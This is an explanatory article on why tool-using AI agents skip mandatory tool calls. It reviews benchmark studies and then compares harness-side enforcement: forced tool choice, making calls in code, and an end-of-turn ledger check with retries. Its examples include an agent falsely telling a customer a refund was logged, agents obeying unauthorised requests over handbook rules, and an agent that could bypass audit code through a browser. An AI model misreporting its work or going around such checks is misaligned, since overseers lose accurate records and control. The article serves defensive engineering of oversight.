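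Differences between cases can't explain the whole gap between paper and live results. On the same 100 cases, three combinations using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 judged 95–99% correctly on paper but succeeded in only 28–52% live. The gap was much smaller in another comparison, where the agent didn't have to construct the action itself. It was given a specific action to assess in both settings, and only its decision was scored, not whether it made every check. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code fell from 100% on paper to 94.9% live, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex fell from 99.0% to 93.9%.

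These results are weaker evidence about explicit rules, because Lin and colleagues didn't tell the agents which facts to establish. The agents had to infer the necessary checks from the task and the tools, so a missed check may reflect poor judgement about what an action requires. The refund agent, by contrast, has a written rule that names the tool.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on written rules. In each of its 65 tasks, an agent does ordinary work, such as handling the day's unread messages, in a simulated company with email, chat, calendars and files. The agent has to follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages that sets out how to do the work. Each task has its own version of the handbook, with different approval limits, deadlines or named authorities, so an agent can't rely on a version it remembers.

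Code checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task, covering required results and forbidden actions. Claude Fable 5, the best of 30 model configurations, met every criterion in 36.2% of runs. Most configurations of leading models scored below 25%. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed criterion, the leaders' scores roughly doubled.

If an agent met each of 12.7 independent criteria 92% of the time, it would meet them all in about 35% of runs and miss at most one in about 73%. Both figures fit the reported pattern. The criteria aren't really independent, and many test whether the work was correct rather than whether a call occurred, so 8% is not an estimate of the skip rate. Still, a fairly low failure rate per requirement is enough to make most long jobs miss at least one requirement.

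OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.1, which probably skip fewer calls. The results so far don't show that better models have made enforcement unnecessary for long procedures, and they don't establish how often a current leading model would break a single, clearly worded rule such as the shop's.

### Why agents skip calls

One cause is randomness in the model's output. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and the software normally draws one according to those probabilities. After a successful refund, the audit call might be by far the most likely continuation, with a small chance of a reply to the customer instead. Over thousands of refunds, the agent will sometimes reply without making the audit call.

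In Anand and colleagues' repeated runs, the same model with the same instructions sometimes passed a task and sometimes failed it. GPT-5.4-mini passed 14 of the 31 telecom tasks on all five attempts, eight on only some attempts, and nine on none. Its average success rate was 56.8%. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have passed all five attempts on about 6% of tasks, but it did so on 45%. The failures therefore depended more on the task than on chance.

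Soni's experiment supports the same conclusion. It ran every model at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most probable fragment of text at each step. The models still skipped 12–29% of the lookups, so random sampling did not cause those skips. When Soni reran one model, QwQ-32B, with random sampling, the share of questions on which it called the tool and used the result properly barely changed, from 75.5% to 75.6%. Lowering the temperature may make an agent more predictable, but it won't remove this kind of skip.

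Long context is another common explanation for skipped calls, and the "instruction fade" that Pydantic describes is one form of it. Some harnesses also compact a long history by replacing older messages with a summary. If the summary left out a refund that had not yet been recorded, the model would no longer have the information needed to tell that it still had to record it.

Some evidence suggests that length has an effect. Panavas and colleagues read through failed runs and repeatedly found agents that had read a rule and later applied its details wrongly. The tasks averaged about 30 tool calls. But they didn't compare the same task with a short and a long handbook, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

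Anand and colleagues found that the airline, retail and telecom tasks seemed harder than the cabin-safety tasks, although the cabin-safety manual was several times as long and came with 148 tools. They attribute this to the customer-service tools having more complicated arguments. Cabin-safety tasks also had fewer checks on average than the airline and retail tasks, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of length. But both the comparison and the skipped calls on single questions show that length is not the only thing that matters. None of these experiments isolates compaction, so its contribution to skipped calls remains a plausible guess.

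Instructions can also conflict. In the handbook tasks, agents often obeyed a plausible request from an email or chat message that the handbook gave the sender no authority to make. For example, a message may ask for an immediate dismissal when the handbook requires someone else's approval. Panavas and colleagues identified this pattern by reading failed runs and don't report how often it occurred. It is good evidence that agents sometimes put a recent request ahead of a standing rule, but less direct evidence about skipped calls, because in many of these failures the agent did something forbidden.

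Habits from training may also lead a model to break a written rule. In Sharma and colleagues' runs, models were not allowed to write to the customer while calling a tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule 449 times, GPT-4.1 broke it 29 times and o4-mini never did. The models worked on the same set of tasks, so the difference probably comes from the models. That would help explain why an instruction that works well on one model can fail on another.

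Pressure to finish the task is consistent with many of the observations, but there is little direct evidence for it. Agents skip lookups and go straight to the change the customer requested. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that does its own arithmetic may be saving time or text. Training could encourage this if developers reward only the outcome, because a run that skips a check and guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that makes the check. None of these studies tests that explanation by changing the reward and measuring how often agents skip calls.

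Lin and colleagues tested explicit urgency in 43 single-action cases, after removing a record that the agent needed before it could properly act. Without urgent wording, DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 23 of the 43 cases and GLM-5.2 in 20. With an urgent tone added to the task, each acted in 18. Qwen3.8-Flash acted in 23 of 42 cases with or without the urgent tone. A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect either. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the results don't support the idea that urgent wording is a major cause.

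In the same experiment, agents across the three models went ahead without the missing record in 66 runs, and in 65 of them the agent had called the tool that should have supplied it. A rule that only required the lookup would not have stopped those 65 runs. The agents were more cautious when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record, acting in only six to ten of the 43 cases.

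A more forceful message may have a larger effect. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with a message in which a user claimed that a manager had approved deleting some accounts and insisted that it was urgent. Agents with every tool available from the start responded safely in 58.3% of 60 trials. Those agents had only a generic system prompt and hints in the tool descriptions, so a clear rule might have produced a better result. The message also combined urgency with a claim of authority, and the study had no calm version for comparison. Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, which makes the system these agents were compared with.

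### Answering from memory

A model may skip a required lookup because it can already produce an answer. It has learned many share prices, drug doses and legal rules in training, and these may be out of date with no sign that they are. Soni's questions recreate this situation, but the benchmark records only the model's answers, so it can't establish where an unsupported value came from.

Elkoussy and Perez used simple arithmetic tools in their training experiment. In a separate study, they asked an agent ten questions about each of 16 public Python projects, such as where a particular function was defined. The agent could list directories and read files. An answer counted as grounded if every identifier, file path and number in it had appeared in a tool result.

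One study compared an ordinary prompt with a strict one that told the model to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. It included 1,917 valid runs from three models.

| Model | Ungrounded answers, ordinary → strict prompt | Correct and grounded | Incorrect but grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.1% → 45.4% | 3.4% → 4.1% | 48.4% → 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% → 96.3% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 3.4% |
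| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% → 86.9% | 0.0% → 3.4% | 1.6% → 9.7% |

The two larger models still gave mostly ungrounded answers under the strict prompt. Most of the additional grounded responses were refusals, which pass the test automatically because they contain no details to verify, but count as incorrect because they don't give the location. Refusing complied with the prompt, but the models could have opened the relevant file and answered the question. The stronger instruction very seldom led to a correct answer supported by evidence.

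The models seem to have relied on memory. With the ordinary prompt, 52.0% of answers about the most popular projects were correct, compared with 24.0% for the least popular, which presumably appear less often in training data. Elkoussy and Perez point out that popularity also correlates with a project's size and complexity, so they can't attribute the drop to memory alone.

The automatic grounding test is also a rough measure. An answer can fail it because of one unsupported detail even if the agent made a useful lookup, so an ungrounded answer doesn't prove that the agent skipped a call. An LLM judge that read the whole trace accepted only 6.4% of answers as fully supported, compared with 20.9% for the test, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance. The experiment shows that answering from memory is a likely cause of skipped lookups, but it doesn't measure how many are skipped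 for that reason.

Relying on memory can't explain why an agent fails to record a refund, because what the model remembers can't replace a new log entry. Most of the calls counted in these studies are lookups that should come before an action or an answer, so the studies offer little direct evidence on how often agents skip calls required after the customer has what they asked for.

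## The case for taking the decision away from the model

The argument for taking the decision away from the model is that a model shouldn't choose whether to make a call that must always happen. If code writes the online shop's audit records, the shop doesn't need to know how often its agent would forget one. When a refund succeeds, the payment system returns the order number, the amount and a success status, which is everything the record needs. The rule also has no exceptions, so a model that chooses whether to make the call can at best match a few lines of code, and will sometimes do worse.

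The shop could use an API setting that forces the model to produce the call, or have ordinary code make the call without the model.

### Forced tool choice

Forced tool choice prevents the model from responding to a single request with only text. Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Function calling*, Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* and AWS's *ToolChoice* describe much the same options under different names. The AWS page covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies.

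| Provider | Model chooses freely | Model must call some tool | Model must call one named tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `auto` | `required` | the function's name |
| Anthropic | `auto` | `any` | `tool`, with a name |
| Google | `AUTO` | `ANY` | `ANY`, with one permitted name |
| Amazon Bedrock | `auto` | `any` | `tool`, with a name |

Some models don't accept these settings. On Bedrock, the named-tool setting works only with Anthropic's Claude 3 models and Amazon's Nova models. Nova gained it in March 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova expands Tool Choice options for Converse API* (2025).

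Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models reject any request that forces a tool call, as does Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejects such requests, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still accepts them. Operators therefore cannot force a tool call on the Claude models they would probably choose for difficult work.

### How constrained decoding works

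In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model checks at each step which tokens, or fragments of text, could still lead to a valid tool call. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens)

Suppose that after a refund the model gives a total probability of 0.97 to tokens that begin a reply to the customer, and 0.03 to the token that opens a tool call. The software permits only the tool call, so its probability becomes 0.03 / 0.03 = 1. The model now makes a call it would almost certainly have skipped. The software also restricts tokens inside the call. If the harness has named `record_refund_audit`, the software permits no other tool name, and after `"amount":` it permits only characters that can form a number.

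An automated assistant on the forum for vLLM, software for running models on one's own hardware, describes this method in the thread *How does `tool_choice` effect vllm?*. It says that when a request requires a tool call, vLLM leaves the formatted prompt unchanged and restricts the output, using techniques such as finite state machines to track which tokens the format allows next. Google similarly describes the model in `ANY` mode as "constrained to always predict a function call". Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a different technique for models that accept forced calls, in which the API writes the opening of the response so that the model has to continue with a tool call.

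These methods control the form of a call but can't make its contents true. If a call requires a number, both 42.00 and 4200.00 are valid, even if only one is correct. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated for Haiku 5.5, forces the model to call a tool that prints sentiment scores. Given a tweet from someone who had four cats and adopted two more, the model produced a positive score of 0.95. Forcing the call ensured that the model would produce a score, but not that the score would be sensible.

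The shop's harness could close this gap by declaring 7731 the only permitted order number and 42.00 the only permitted amount. But a harness that can declare those values has everything it needs to make the audit call itself.

### Limits of forced tool choice

The harness has to determine when to switch the setting on, which is easy for some rules. The website assistant that Fathoms described was supposed to search the site before every answer, so a harness could force a search on the first pass after each user message and then return to `auto`. The assistant would then search even when a visitor wrote only "thanks", which is the kind of unnecessary call that Soni counted using control questions. On Anthropic's API, changing the setting between requests also invalidates the cached messages, so the API has to process the conversation again.

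Leaving the setting on causes a worse problem, because a model that must always call a tool can never produce the text-only output that ends the agent loop. In an example from the vLLM thread, a user had asked about the weather in Boston, and the history already contained the call and its result, "sunny, 24°C". The model reported the weather when tool choice wasn't forced, but requested it again when it was. Repeating a weather lookup is harmless, but repeating `issue_refund` could pay the customer twice. *Controlling Use*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, warns that a step set to run after an agent's work never starts if the agent always makes a tool call.

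One solution is to turn the reply into a tool. Albert builds a text-message assistant with two tools, `send_text_to_user` and `get_customer_info`, and requires it to call one of them every time. OpenAI's *Using Tool Required for Customer Service* also requires a tool call on every request to the model. This lets the agent talk to the customer, but it doesn't ensure that the model calls any particular tool, because it can always call the reply tool instead.

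The shop could combine this design with a list of permitted tools. The harness would leave the reply tool off the list until the refund had its record. The model could still look up an order or make the audit call, but it couldn't answer the customer. The harness would need a cap on the number of passes, in case the model kept looking up orders, and a fallback for when it reached the cap.

Forcing a call can also stop the model from reasoning first. In Albert's printed results, Haiku 5.5 used 159 tokens thinking and replied in text when given a tweet about a meal and a free choice of response, but used no thinking tokens when the call was forced. This loss matters little if the model only has to copy an order number, but could matter a lot if it has to judge which of several orders the customer meant. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between providers, says Claude Fable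 5.1 doesn't allow forced calls because the model always thinks before it responds and a forced call would skip that step.

FutureSearch, whose research product makes tens of thousands of model calls a day, describes a workaround for earlier Claude models in *LLM API Differences That Break Your Code*. It first sends a request with thinking on and lets the model choose whether to call a tool. If no tool call comes back, FutureSearch sends a second request with thinking off and a forced call. This can't work on Fable 5.2, which rejects both forced calls and attempts to turn thinking off.

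For such models, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends instead that the developer leave the setting at `auto` and add an instruction in a system message after the customer's latest message. In Anthropic's example, a customer asks whether opened headphones can still be returned. The added message tells the model that the application requires a search of the help centre and that its response must begin with that call. The model can still ignore this message. Strict mode, a separate option, ensures only that any call the model makes has valid arguments. An operator who relied on forced choice to guarantee a call would lose that guarantee on upgrading to Fable 5.1, though the loss would be easy to notice because the old request fails with an error.

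The available settings also have a gap between "call some tool" and "call only this tool". In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a way to guarantee one specific call while letting the model make others alongside it. A reply confirmed that OpenAI's API had no such mode and endorsed the user's workaround:

1. Require the model to call at least one tool.
2. Check whether the necessary call is among those it made.
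3. If it isn't, send another request that forces that call.

The extra request is needed only when the model omits the call. Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception to the gap. When Albert forced the sentiment tool on the tweet about cats, the model called both that tool and a calculator in the same response. A developer who wants only the forced call has to disable parallel calls separately.

Forced tool choice removes the model's option to skip a call, but other parts of the system can still fail, so the harness should confirm that the call arrived. AG2's developers found that Together AI, a company that hosts open models, didn't always apply the setting and sometimes returned no tool call. A response can also hit its length limit partway through a call.

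### Making the call in code

OpenAI's advice on tool design goes further than forcing calls. It recommends that developers use code instead of the model where possible, and combine functions that always run in sequence. For example, if `mark_location()` always follows `query_location()`, the query function should also mark the location. OpenAI also advises against asking the model for arguments that the program already knows. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, code can supply the order number, so the refund function shouldn't include it as a parameter.

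The audit rule fits this advice closely. The smallest change is to have the harness make the audit call as soon as it sees a successful refund:

```
for call in output.tool_calls:
    result = run(call)
    if call.name == "issue_refund" and result.status == "success":
        result.audit = record_refund_audit(
            order_id=result.order_id,
            amount=result.amount)
    history.append(result)
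```

The model no longer needs `record_refund_audit` in its list of tools, so it can't skip the call, duplicate it or enter the wrong amount. The audit result goes into the history with the refund result, so the model has grounds to tell the customer that the shop has logged the refund. The change also saves time because the model doesn't have to generate the audit call. It produces three outputs (the identity check, the refund and the reply) instead of the four in the compliant trace at the start.

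The audit service can still be down when the harness calls it. The harness then has to retry the call and alert someone if the retries fail, but both are standard engineering, and neither depends on the wording of a prompt.

This version covers only refunds that go through this harness. If the shop later builds a second agent, or an employee runs a script that calls `issue_refund` directly, those refunds will have no audit records. The shop can cover them all by moving the audit step into `issue_refund` itself, so that every call creates a record even if the person who wrote the calling code didn't know about the rule.

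Even if one function handles both steps, the server might crash after the payment goes through and before the function writes the record, and a missing record is easy to overlook. If the refund and the record were rows in the same database, the developer could use a transaction, which saves both or neither. But a payment company's system is outside the shop's database, so the function should write a record marked "pending" before it requests the payment, and mark it "complete" afterwards. A scheduled job can then look for records that have stayed pending for more than a few minutes and check with the payment company whether the payment went through.

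The shop may not control the code inside another company's tool, but it can usually write a small function that calls the tool and then makes the record, and give the agent only that function.

A larger change is to turn the whole procedure into a fixed workflow, with the model working inside individual steps:

```
request = model_extract(customer_message)
if not verify_identity(request.order_id):
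    return ask_for_identification()
refund = issue_refund(request.order_id, request.amount)
if refund.status == "success":
    record_refund_audit(refund.order_id, refund.amount)
return model_write_reply(refund)
```

Here the model interprets the customer's message and writes the reply, while code determines the order of events. The code enforces both the identity check and the audit record, and a reviewer can read the procedure in a few lines. But the workflow is less flexible than an agent. A customer might ask for a refund on the kettle, then change her mind and ask about a replacement lid. An agent can follow the conversation, but the workflow needs a programmed route for each direction the conversation might take. As routes multiply, they become harder to test, and a customer whose request fits none of them gets stuck or goes to a human.

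The shop can also let the model choose the order of its tool calls but make the refund tool require proof that the identity check ran. Suppose `verify_identity` returns a random code and `issue_refund` requires that code as an argument. The model can still skip the identity check, but then it has no valid code and the refund fails. The code has to be long and random, and the refund tool has to look it up and confirm that it belongs to this order. Otherwise the model could make one up or reuse one from an earlier customer. Requiring `identity_checked=true` instead would be much weaker, because the model can write `true` without checking anything.

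Receipts suit prerequisites better than obligations. The shop could make replying a tool call that requires an audit receipt, but most replies don't follow a refund and so have no receipt. Making the argument optional would let the model leave it out even after a refund. The reply tool could look up whether any refund still lacks a record, but then the receipt would add little. For the audit rule, having `issue_refund` create the record is simpler and leaves fewer ways to fail.

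The same approach could prevent many of the skipped lookups that Anand and colleagues found in longer procedures. A tool that changes an order can fetch the order's status itself and reject a change that the status doesn't allow, so the check no longer depends on the model. This works when code can complete the check alone. An identity check often needs a one-time code or date of birth from the customer, so a tool can require the check but can't complete it alone.

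### Salesforce's move to scripted steps

Salesforce has made a similar change to Agentforce, its platform for building agents. According to Salesforce, the LLM in the earlier version made every decision during the conversation, from interpreting the request to selecting actions, with "no guaranteed path through the workflow". Small differences in context or in the model's output could lead an agent to take different steps for the same request. Salesforce considers this acceptable for many interactions but not for multi-stage procedures that a company has to audit and reproduce, such as approving a loan, transferring inventory or triaging a patient.

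Salesforce's Agent Script is a language for writing an agent's behaviour in a single text file that mixes fixed rules with natural-language instructions. The fixed parts run the same way every time, and the model handles the rest. Winkelmeyer (2025), who leads Salesforce's developer advocacy team, introduced it in October 2025 during a pilot, with a public beta due that November. Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* contrasts this approach with agents that rely on long natural-language prompts, which it says can produce inconsistent and unpredictable results. Salesforce now urges customers to move away from both rigid chatbots and purely prompt-driven agents, and suggests small, separate scripts for tasks such as identity checks.

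Salesforce had good commercial reasons to leave as much as possible to the model, since that makes agents quicker to build and easier to sell to people who can't program. Its conclusion that "models are not enough", which it attributes partly to lessons from customers, is therefore some evidence that prompts alone caused trouble in practice. But the company is also promoting a new product, and its account gives no measurements of how often the older agents skipped a step or how much the scripts helped. Models have also improved since late 2025. Salesforce no longer relies on prompts alone to control its agents, but it still uses the model for everything that doesn't need a fixed path.

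### Calls that need judgement

Code can make a mandatory tool call without the model if the trigger and the arguments are both already in structured data. If either depends on what someone meant, the model still has to interpret that part.

| Rule | How the harness knows it applies | Source of the arguments | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every refund | Refund result | Refund result | Code makes the call |
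| Record every refund with a written reason | Refund result | Partly the model | Reason as a required argument of `issue_refund` |
| Search the site before every answer | A new user message | The model | Forced tool choice |
| Report every injury or near miss | Only by interpreting the message | The model | Instruction, or a forced yes-or-no assessment |

Refund records commonly require a written reason, because an auditor may want to know why the shop returned the money as well as how much. Code can't explain why a particular complaint deserved a refund. It could copy the customer's message into the record, which may be enough for a broken kettle, but not if the agent made an exception to the returns policy and someone needs to review that decision.

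The shop can split the work between the model and the tool by adding a required `reason` argument to `issue_refund`. The model writes the reason when it proposes the refund, and the tool stores it in the audit record with the order number and the amount. If the model leaves the reason out, the tool rejects the refund before any money moves. This is better than asking for the reason afterwards, when the customer already has the money and the model is about to write its reply.

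Making the reason a required argument ensures only that the field contains something. The model could write "customer request" 2,000 times a month, and every record would pass. A minimum length would produce longer reasons but not necessarily better ones. Their quality still depends on the instructions, the model's ability and someone reading a sample of the records.

Injury reports are harder, because code can't recognise the trigger in a message about a kettle that "went off like a firework". The shop could force the model to call an assessment tool after every customer message, with one yes-or-no argument for whether the message describes an injury or a near miss. If the answer is yes, the harness can require the report. The model might still answer incorrectly, but it can't skip the question, and staff can check a sample of the recorded "no" answers for mistakes. This adds a model call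 for every message, and most messages will be about deliveries and returns. On Claude models that reject forced calls, the assessment would have to be a separate request whose output the harness checks.

Fixed code can also fail, usually in a consistent way. If a programmer forgets that the payment system reports partial refunds with the status "partial", the harness will record none of them. A model might have treated a partial refund as a refund and recorded it. Consistent failures are usually easier to find and permanently fix than random omissions in one case out of 200, but they can do more damage until someone finds them.

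Writing the code also takes effort, which limits how many rules an operator can enforce with it. Turning one of the long handbooks from Panavas and colleagues' tests into functions and workflows would be a large software project, and each policy change would need a programmer. An operator is more likely to enforce in code only the few calls whose omission would cause serious problems and leave the rest to the model.

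Code in a tool also enforces a rule only when the agent uses that tool. A support agent with three narrow functions can pay a customer only through `issue_refund`. But an agent that can operate a web browser might issue the refund on the payment company's site, bypassing both the harness's refund code and the audit step inside `issue_refund`. The shop would have to block the agent from that site or get its audit records from the payment company.

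## The case for checking the trace before a response goes out

Code can make a required call by itself only if it has everything the call needs. Suppose the online shop also requires the agent to book a courier with `book_collection` after it refunds a faulty appliance. The harness can detect from the refund that a collection is due, but the address and the day have to come from the conversation. An end-of-turn check suits this kind of rule because it lets the model decide how to handle the conversation but doesn't let it finish until it has made the required calls.

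When code can recognise the trigger, the check is a lookup in recorded data, so it needs no second model and gives the same result every time. It works with models that reject forced tool calls, because it acts on output the model has already produced. Each rule consists of a trigger, a required call and the arguments that have to agree, so adding the collection rule takes one more line in a list, whereas a fixed workflow would need a new step on every route that can lead to a refund. The harness also counts each withheld reply as a skip, so the shop can measure its skip rate on real customers.

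### The procedure

The harness keeps a ledger of open obligations. A successful refund opens an entry, and a successful audit call with the same order number and amount closes it. When the model produces text and no tool call, the harness checks the ledger before it delivers the response.

```
ledger = {}        # open obligations: order number -> amount
retries = 0
while True:
    output = model(history, tools)
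    history.append(output)
    for call in output.tool_calls:
        result = run(call)
        history.append(result)
        if result.status != "success":
            continue
        if call.name == "issue_refund":
            ledger[result.order_id] = result.amount
        elif call.name == "record_refund_audit":
            if ledger.get(call.order_id) == call.amount:
                del ledger[call.order_id]
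    if output.tool_calls:
        continue
    if not ledger:
        deliver(output.text)
        break
    if retries == 2:
        escalate(ledger)
        break
    retries += 1
    history.append(list_missing_calls(ledger))
```

The non-compliant refund trace ended at step 6, with a reply that falsely claimed the shop had logged the refund. With the check in place, the run continues:

| Step | Event | Open entries |
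|---|---|---|
| 4 | Call: `issue_refund(order_id="7731", amount=42.00)` | None |
| 5 | Result: success | 7731, $42.00 |
| 6 | The model drafts its reply, and the harness withholds it | 7731, $42.00 |
| 7 | The harness tells the model which call is missing | 7731, $42.00 |
| 8 | Call: `record_refund_audit(order_id="7731", amount=42.00)` | 7731, $42.00 |
| 9 | Result: recorded | None |
| 10 | The model replies, and the harness delivers the reply | None |

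The message at step 7 might read: "Reply not sent. The $42.00 refund for order 7731 succeeded but has no audit record. Call `record_refund_audit` with that order number and amount, then reply. Do not repeat the refund." The harness fills in the order number and amount from the ledger, so the model only has to copy them.

Some harnesses send a more general reminder. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a coding agent built by LangChain, which makes software for agents. When the agent tries to exit, the harness intercepts it and reminds it to verify its work against the task. A general reminder makes sense there because code can't list in advance what each programming task needs. When an audit record is missing, the harness can identify the exact call required, so the reminder should name it.

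If the agent refunds a kettle and later refunds the delivery charge on the same order, the second ledger entry overwrites the first. The payment system's refund number would be a safer key, if the audit tool also records it.

An entry should close when the audit service reports success, not when the model sends the call. Success can come long after the call under OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, which lets the model continue working while it waits for a tool's result. The harness also has to hold the reply while an asynchronous refund is in progress, because the refund could otherwise succeed and open an entry after the customer has received the final answer.

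### How much retries repair

Suppose a large retailer issues 40,000 refunds a month and its agent skips the audit call after 2% of them. That leaves 800 refunds without a record. If each retry repairs 90% of the cases that reach it, the number remaining after k retries is

40,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9)^k

which is 80 after one retry and 8 after two. The retries are cheap. There are 880 of them, and each adds about two model outputs, the audit call and a new reply, to a monthly total of roughly 160,000.

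The figure of 8 is optimistic because it assumes that every case has the same 90% chance of repair on every attempt. The cases that survive a first retry are likely to be harder than the rest. Suppose that 700 of the 800 misses are simple lapses, which a reminder repairs 98% of the time, and the other 100 are harder cases, which it repairs only 34% of the time. The first retry still repairs 90% overall and leaves 80 cases, but 66 of them are the harder kind. The second retry then leaves about 44 cases instead of 8. If there were 80 hard cases and a reminder never worked on them, all 80 would remain after any number of retries.

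Failures clustered this way in Anand and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-5.4-mini, so a second attempt at a failed task was likely to fail too. Those agents restarted from scratch, without a message naming the call they had missed, so the retailer's repair rate could be much higher. The retailer would still have to measure its second retry separately from its first.

Failures can also cluster in time. At 40,000 refunds a month, the retailer issues about 55 an hour. If the audit service goes down for two hours, about 110 refunds can't be recorded, whatever the model does, and two retries within the same minute will fail for the same reason. A software update can also affect many runs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about worse responses to three separate changes in its products. A change like that could raise the skip rate and lower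 the repair rate at the same time.

The check will also sometimes be wrong. If it withholds 0.1% of the 39,200 replies that followed a proper audit call, that adds 39 cases a month, and retries won't help because the agent has already made the call. Under the optimistic estimate, staff would receive 39 false alarms along with 8 real omissions. Testing the matching code carefully may therefore save them more work than adding a third retry.

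### When retries run out

After the last retry, the harness can obtain the call some other way, send a safe reply or pass the case to a person.

The harness already has the order number and amount for an audit record, so it can make that call itself. If the model has to supply the arguments, the harness can force the call on models that allow this, the workaround OpenAI's support account endorsed in *Feature request*.

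If code can make the audit call after two retries, it could also make the call straight after the refund, without any retries. That is the better design for the audit rule, and it leaves the end-of-turn check useful mainly as a backstop. Retries are more useful for calls such as `book_collection`, which need something only the model can extract or write.

A safe reply contains only what the tool results support, such as "Your refund of $42.00 for order 7731 has gone through." Code generates this reply from the payment system's response and discards the model's draft. Sending nothing would be worse, since the customer may then ask for the refund again.

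A person who receives the case needs the open entry, the trace and the errors from each attempt. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a run can wait for that person. When a tool requires approval, the run pauses before the call, and the application can save the run's state. The same run resumes once someone approves or rejects the call, even if that takes a long time. This mechanism reviews calls that the model proposes, so it can't detect a missing one. The retailer could still use it by adding a `close_without_record` tool that requires approval. An agent that can't complete a record would then have a legitimate way to ask for an exception.

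The right response depends on why the obligation is open:

| What the harness finds | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No audit call | Tell the model which call is missing | The harness makes the call |
| An audit record with the wrong amount | Tell the model both amounts and ask for a correction | A person corrects the record |
| The audit service is down | Send the safe reply and repeat the same call later | A person investigates |
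| No collection booked, although the customer has given a day | Tell the model which call is missing | A person books it |
| No collection booked, and the customer hasn't given a day | Let the agent ask, and keep the entry open | A person contacts the customer |
| The audit system has no such order | Send the safe reply and pass the case to a person | |

An end-of-turn check that withholds every reply would make the fifth case impossible to complete, because the agent can't book a collection without asking the customer for a day, and can't ask without replying. One solution is an `ask_customer` tool that the agent calls with the name of the open entry. The harness delivers the question and leaves the entry open for the next turn. The harness should allow this only for rules that depend on the customer, and only a few times, or the model could postpone an obligation indefinitely.

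The customer may also close the chat before answering. The runtime then has no later reply to withhold, so a scheduled job has to look for entries that have stayed open too long.

### Duplicate calls

A retry can repeat a completed action. A model that receives "the refund process is incomplete" might reasonably call `issue_refund` again. The suggested message is meant to prevent this by stating that the refund succeeded, but it can't block a second call. The harness can also remove `issue_refund` from the tool list until the ledger is empty.

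A timeout is harder to handle because the audit service may have saved the record even though its response was lost. The ledger then still has an open entry, and the next attempt creates a second record. The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid processing it twice. The retailer should derive the key from the refund number, because if the harness generated a new key for each attempt, the audit service would save a new record for every retry.

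### Text that has already reached the customer

Many chat products stream a reply, displaying it as the model writes it. A check that runs once the reply is complete can add a correction but can't withhold text that has already been shown. OpenAI provides streaming and blocking examples for its Guardrails library, a set of ready-made checks. The streaming version, labelled fast, shows text while the checks run, and the blocking version, labelled slow, finishes the checks before showing any.

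A ledger avoids most of this trade-off. Only a tool result can open an entry, so the harness can check for open obligations before the model starts writing. If the ledger is empty and no refund is in progress, the harness can stream the text immediately, and it has to hold text back only while something is open. In the compliant refund trace, the audit record exists before the model begins its reply, so the check doesn't make the customer wait longer. A check on what the reply claims, like the one in Bouchekir and colleagues' in-car assistant, has to wait for the complete draft.

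### Keeping the ledger outside the model's context

The harness should store the ledger outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove an open entry. It can also use the ledger to restore entries that the model's context has lost. Anthropic documents a Claude Code hook that runs after each compaction and adds text to the model's context. That text could include a list of open entries.

In a small demonstration from nader's *Agent Hooks*, one hook runs the project's tests after each code edit and writes the result to `last_quality_gate.json`. When the agent tries to finish, another hook reads that file and blocks it from finishing if the last result was a failure, so the decision depends on the recorded test result rather than the agent's memory of it.

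State held in a running program can also be lost. *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, a thread on LangChain's forum, describes a package that checks the order of an agent's tool calls. Its first version stored the agent's current position in the procedure on a Python object. A reviewer pointed out that this position would be lost whenever a run paused for human approval and resumed, and that simultaneous runs sharing the object could overwrite each other's positions. The next version saved the position with the rest of the run's state, under a separate identifier for each conversation.

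The same mistake would be worse with a ledger of obligations. A harness that restarted with an empty ledger would have no reason to withhold any reply, so it would deliver them all without raising an error. A nightly comparison of payments with the audit log, like the one the shop's finance team makes, would find the missing records, including those from runs that ended without a final response.

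### Three official implementations

The official documentation for three widely used products describes hooks or checks that a developer could use for this purpose. Anthropic's Claude Code has a Stop hook. OpenAI's *Guardrails* covers output guardrails in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. LangChain's *Custom middleware* explains how to insert code between the steps of the agent loop. None of the three products includes a ledger of obligations, so the developer has to write one.

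| Product | When the check runs | What happens when it fails | Limit on retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | After the agent has finished responding | The turn continues, and Claude receives the reason | Eight in a row without a tool call |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | On the final output | The run stops with an error | Left to the application |
| LangChain | After each model response | The developer's code decides, and can send the run back to the model | Left to the developer |

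LangChain's version is closest to the pseudocode. Code wrapped around each tool call can update the ledger, and an `after_model` hook can inspect it. If the model has produced a final response while an entry is open, the hook can add a message and jump back to the model. Middleware can also add its own fields to the agent's state, so the ledger can be stored outside the messages.

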